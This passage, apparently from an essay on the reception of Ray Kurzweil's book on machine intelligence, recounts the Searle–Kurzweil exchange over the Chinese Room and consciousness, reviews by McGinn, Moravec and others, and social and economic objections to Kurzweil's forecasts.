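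Kurzweil answered Searle in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed on 20 May. He protested that growing computing power was "only a small part of the story". He said Searle had hardly mentioned his primary thesis, that researchers would learn how to organise this power by reverse engineering the brain. Searle replied that the book contained almost nothing about how the brain works.

Kurzweil was right that he had never relied on hardware alone, but his answer creates a problem for his dates. He could estimate dates for computing power from a curve, but for reverse engineering the brain he had some promising early experiments and an analogy with the Human Genome Project. If reverse engineering is the primary thesis, the more important part of the forecast has no timetable of its own.

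### Consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in the *New York Times* on 3 January, together with *Robot* by the roboticist Hans Moravec and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld. Tech Monitor reported that he judged Kurzweil's the best of the three. He objected that all three relied too much on the Turing test, which he dismissed as behaviorism, the view that outward behavior is all there is to the mind. He also thought nobody should assume we can build a conscious machine while we know so little about how the brain produces consciousness. But he mostly accepted the technical forecasts without question.

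McGinn endorsed the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that Searle had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one without understanding any of the Chinese.

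Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, called this argument absurd. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of intelligent conversation. (Kurzweil's figure for the brain implies more than 600 million years at one step per second.) Moravec argued that the understanding was in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, and that the man could not be expected to find it there. He did not discuss McGinn's view of the technical forecasts.

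In his own review, Searle applied the argument to chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second and scored them with a formula its programmers had designed. Searle argued that Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess pieces only because people interpreted them that way, so it was not thinking about chess or anything else. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic only in the sense that people can use its results.

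This led Searle to his main distinction, between simulating a process and duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza. Likewise, he argued, a simulation of a brain would not be conscious, because it would model the brain's processes without their power to cause consciousness. Kurzweil had forecast that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". He concluded that "increased computational power by itself is no evidence whatever for consciousness in computers".

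Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and that he was proposing re-creations of the brain that were "functionally equivalent" in this sense. Implants had already replaced some functions of the nervous system in deaf people. He agreed with Moravec that the man in the Chinese Room is only one part of the system, writing, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do."

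Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of other materials, provided it had the necessary causal powers. But he found "functionally equivalent" ambiguous, since it could mean behaving as if conscious or actually being conscious. He also noted that the example of implants is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that people will become "software, not hardware", since an artificial stomach digests food because of what its hardware does.

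Searle's reply on the Chinese Room is less convincing. He argued that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, the whole system can't either, but Kurzweil had denied this. The underlying disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything, or more like arithmetic, where a simulated calculator gives real sums. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, took the second view and suggested that a machine becomes conscious by attributing feelings and beliefs to itself. Kurzweil accepted that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively, so he had no test for consciousness to offer.

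Most of this doesn't affect the forecasts for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Even if Searle is right and machines feel nothing, they could still persuade most people in 2029 that they are conscious, and they could teach, translate or do most of the work in a factory. Searle's argument matters much more for 2099, when Kurzweil expects most people to exist as software. If Searle is right, scanning a brain and running the copy might preserve someone's behaviour but not their experience, and the immortality Kurzweil describes would be worthless to them.

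Dewdney's version of the objection does affect the forecast for 2029. He suspected that a machine without feelings might pass the Turing test for a while but would sooner or later seem "not quite all 'there'". Unlike Searle's argument, this is a prediction about behaviour that long conversations could test. Talbott complained that Kurzweil did not distinguish technical predictions from claims about the mind. He also quoted Diane Proudfoot, who wrote in her *Science* review that Kurzweil's mistakes in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future".

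### The picture of society

Killheffer thought Kurzweil had neglected the social side of his forecasts. He asked how much it would cost to copy a mind into a computer, who could afford it, and why people would want to. Kurzweil expected some opposition to technology, but Killheffer thought many people who weren't hostile to machines would also decline. This is a serious objection to forecasts about what most people will do, as the failure of the dictation forecast later showed.

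Sawyer raised the related problem that much of the world did not even have telephones, so most people would need to become rich before they could move into a virtual world that was supposed to make everyone rich. He also doubted that people and more intelligent machines would live together peacefully, and expected people to lose any conflict.

Holt disputed that computers had done much for the economy. Citing a 1998 book by the economist Daniel Sichel, he put their contribution to growth at 0.15 percent a year. The estimate was relevant to Kurzweil's forecast of a long economic expansion, but it was already going out of date. In 2000, Sichel and Stephen Oliner attributed about two-thirds of the recent rise in American productivity growth to information technology.

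Searle asked who would vote, own the house and stay married if someone made a thousand copies of himself, and wrote that Kurzweil did not address this problem. Kurzweil correctly replied that the book did discuss such legal questions. In the book, Molly's census commission faces much the same problem, although Kurzweil gives no solution.

Publishers Weekly found some of the predictions bizarre and the conversations with Molly awkward, and concluded that Kurzweil "isn't much of a writer".

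Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the forecasts seriously enough to argue in *Wired* in April 2000 that researchers should give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In the 2002 volume *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Kurzweil replied to Searle and other critics. The debate had begun at a conference at Lake Tahoe in the autumn of 1998, as its moderator recalls in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021).
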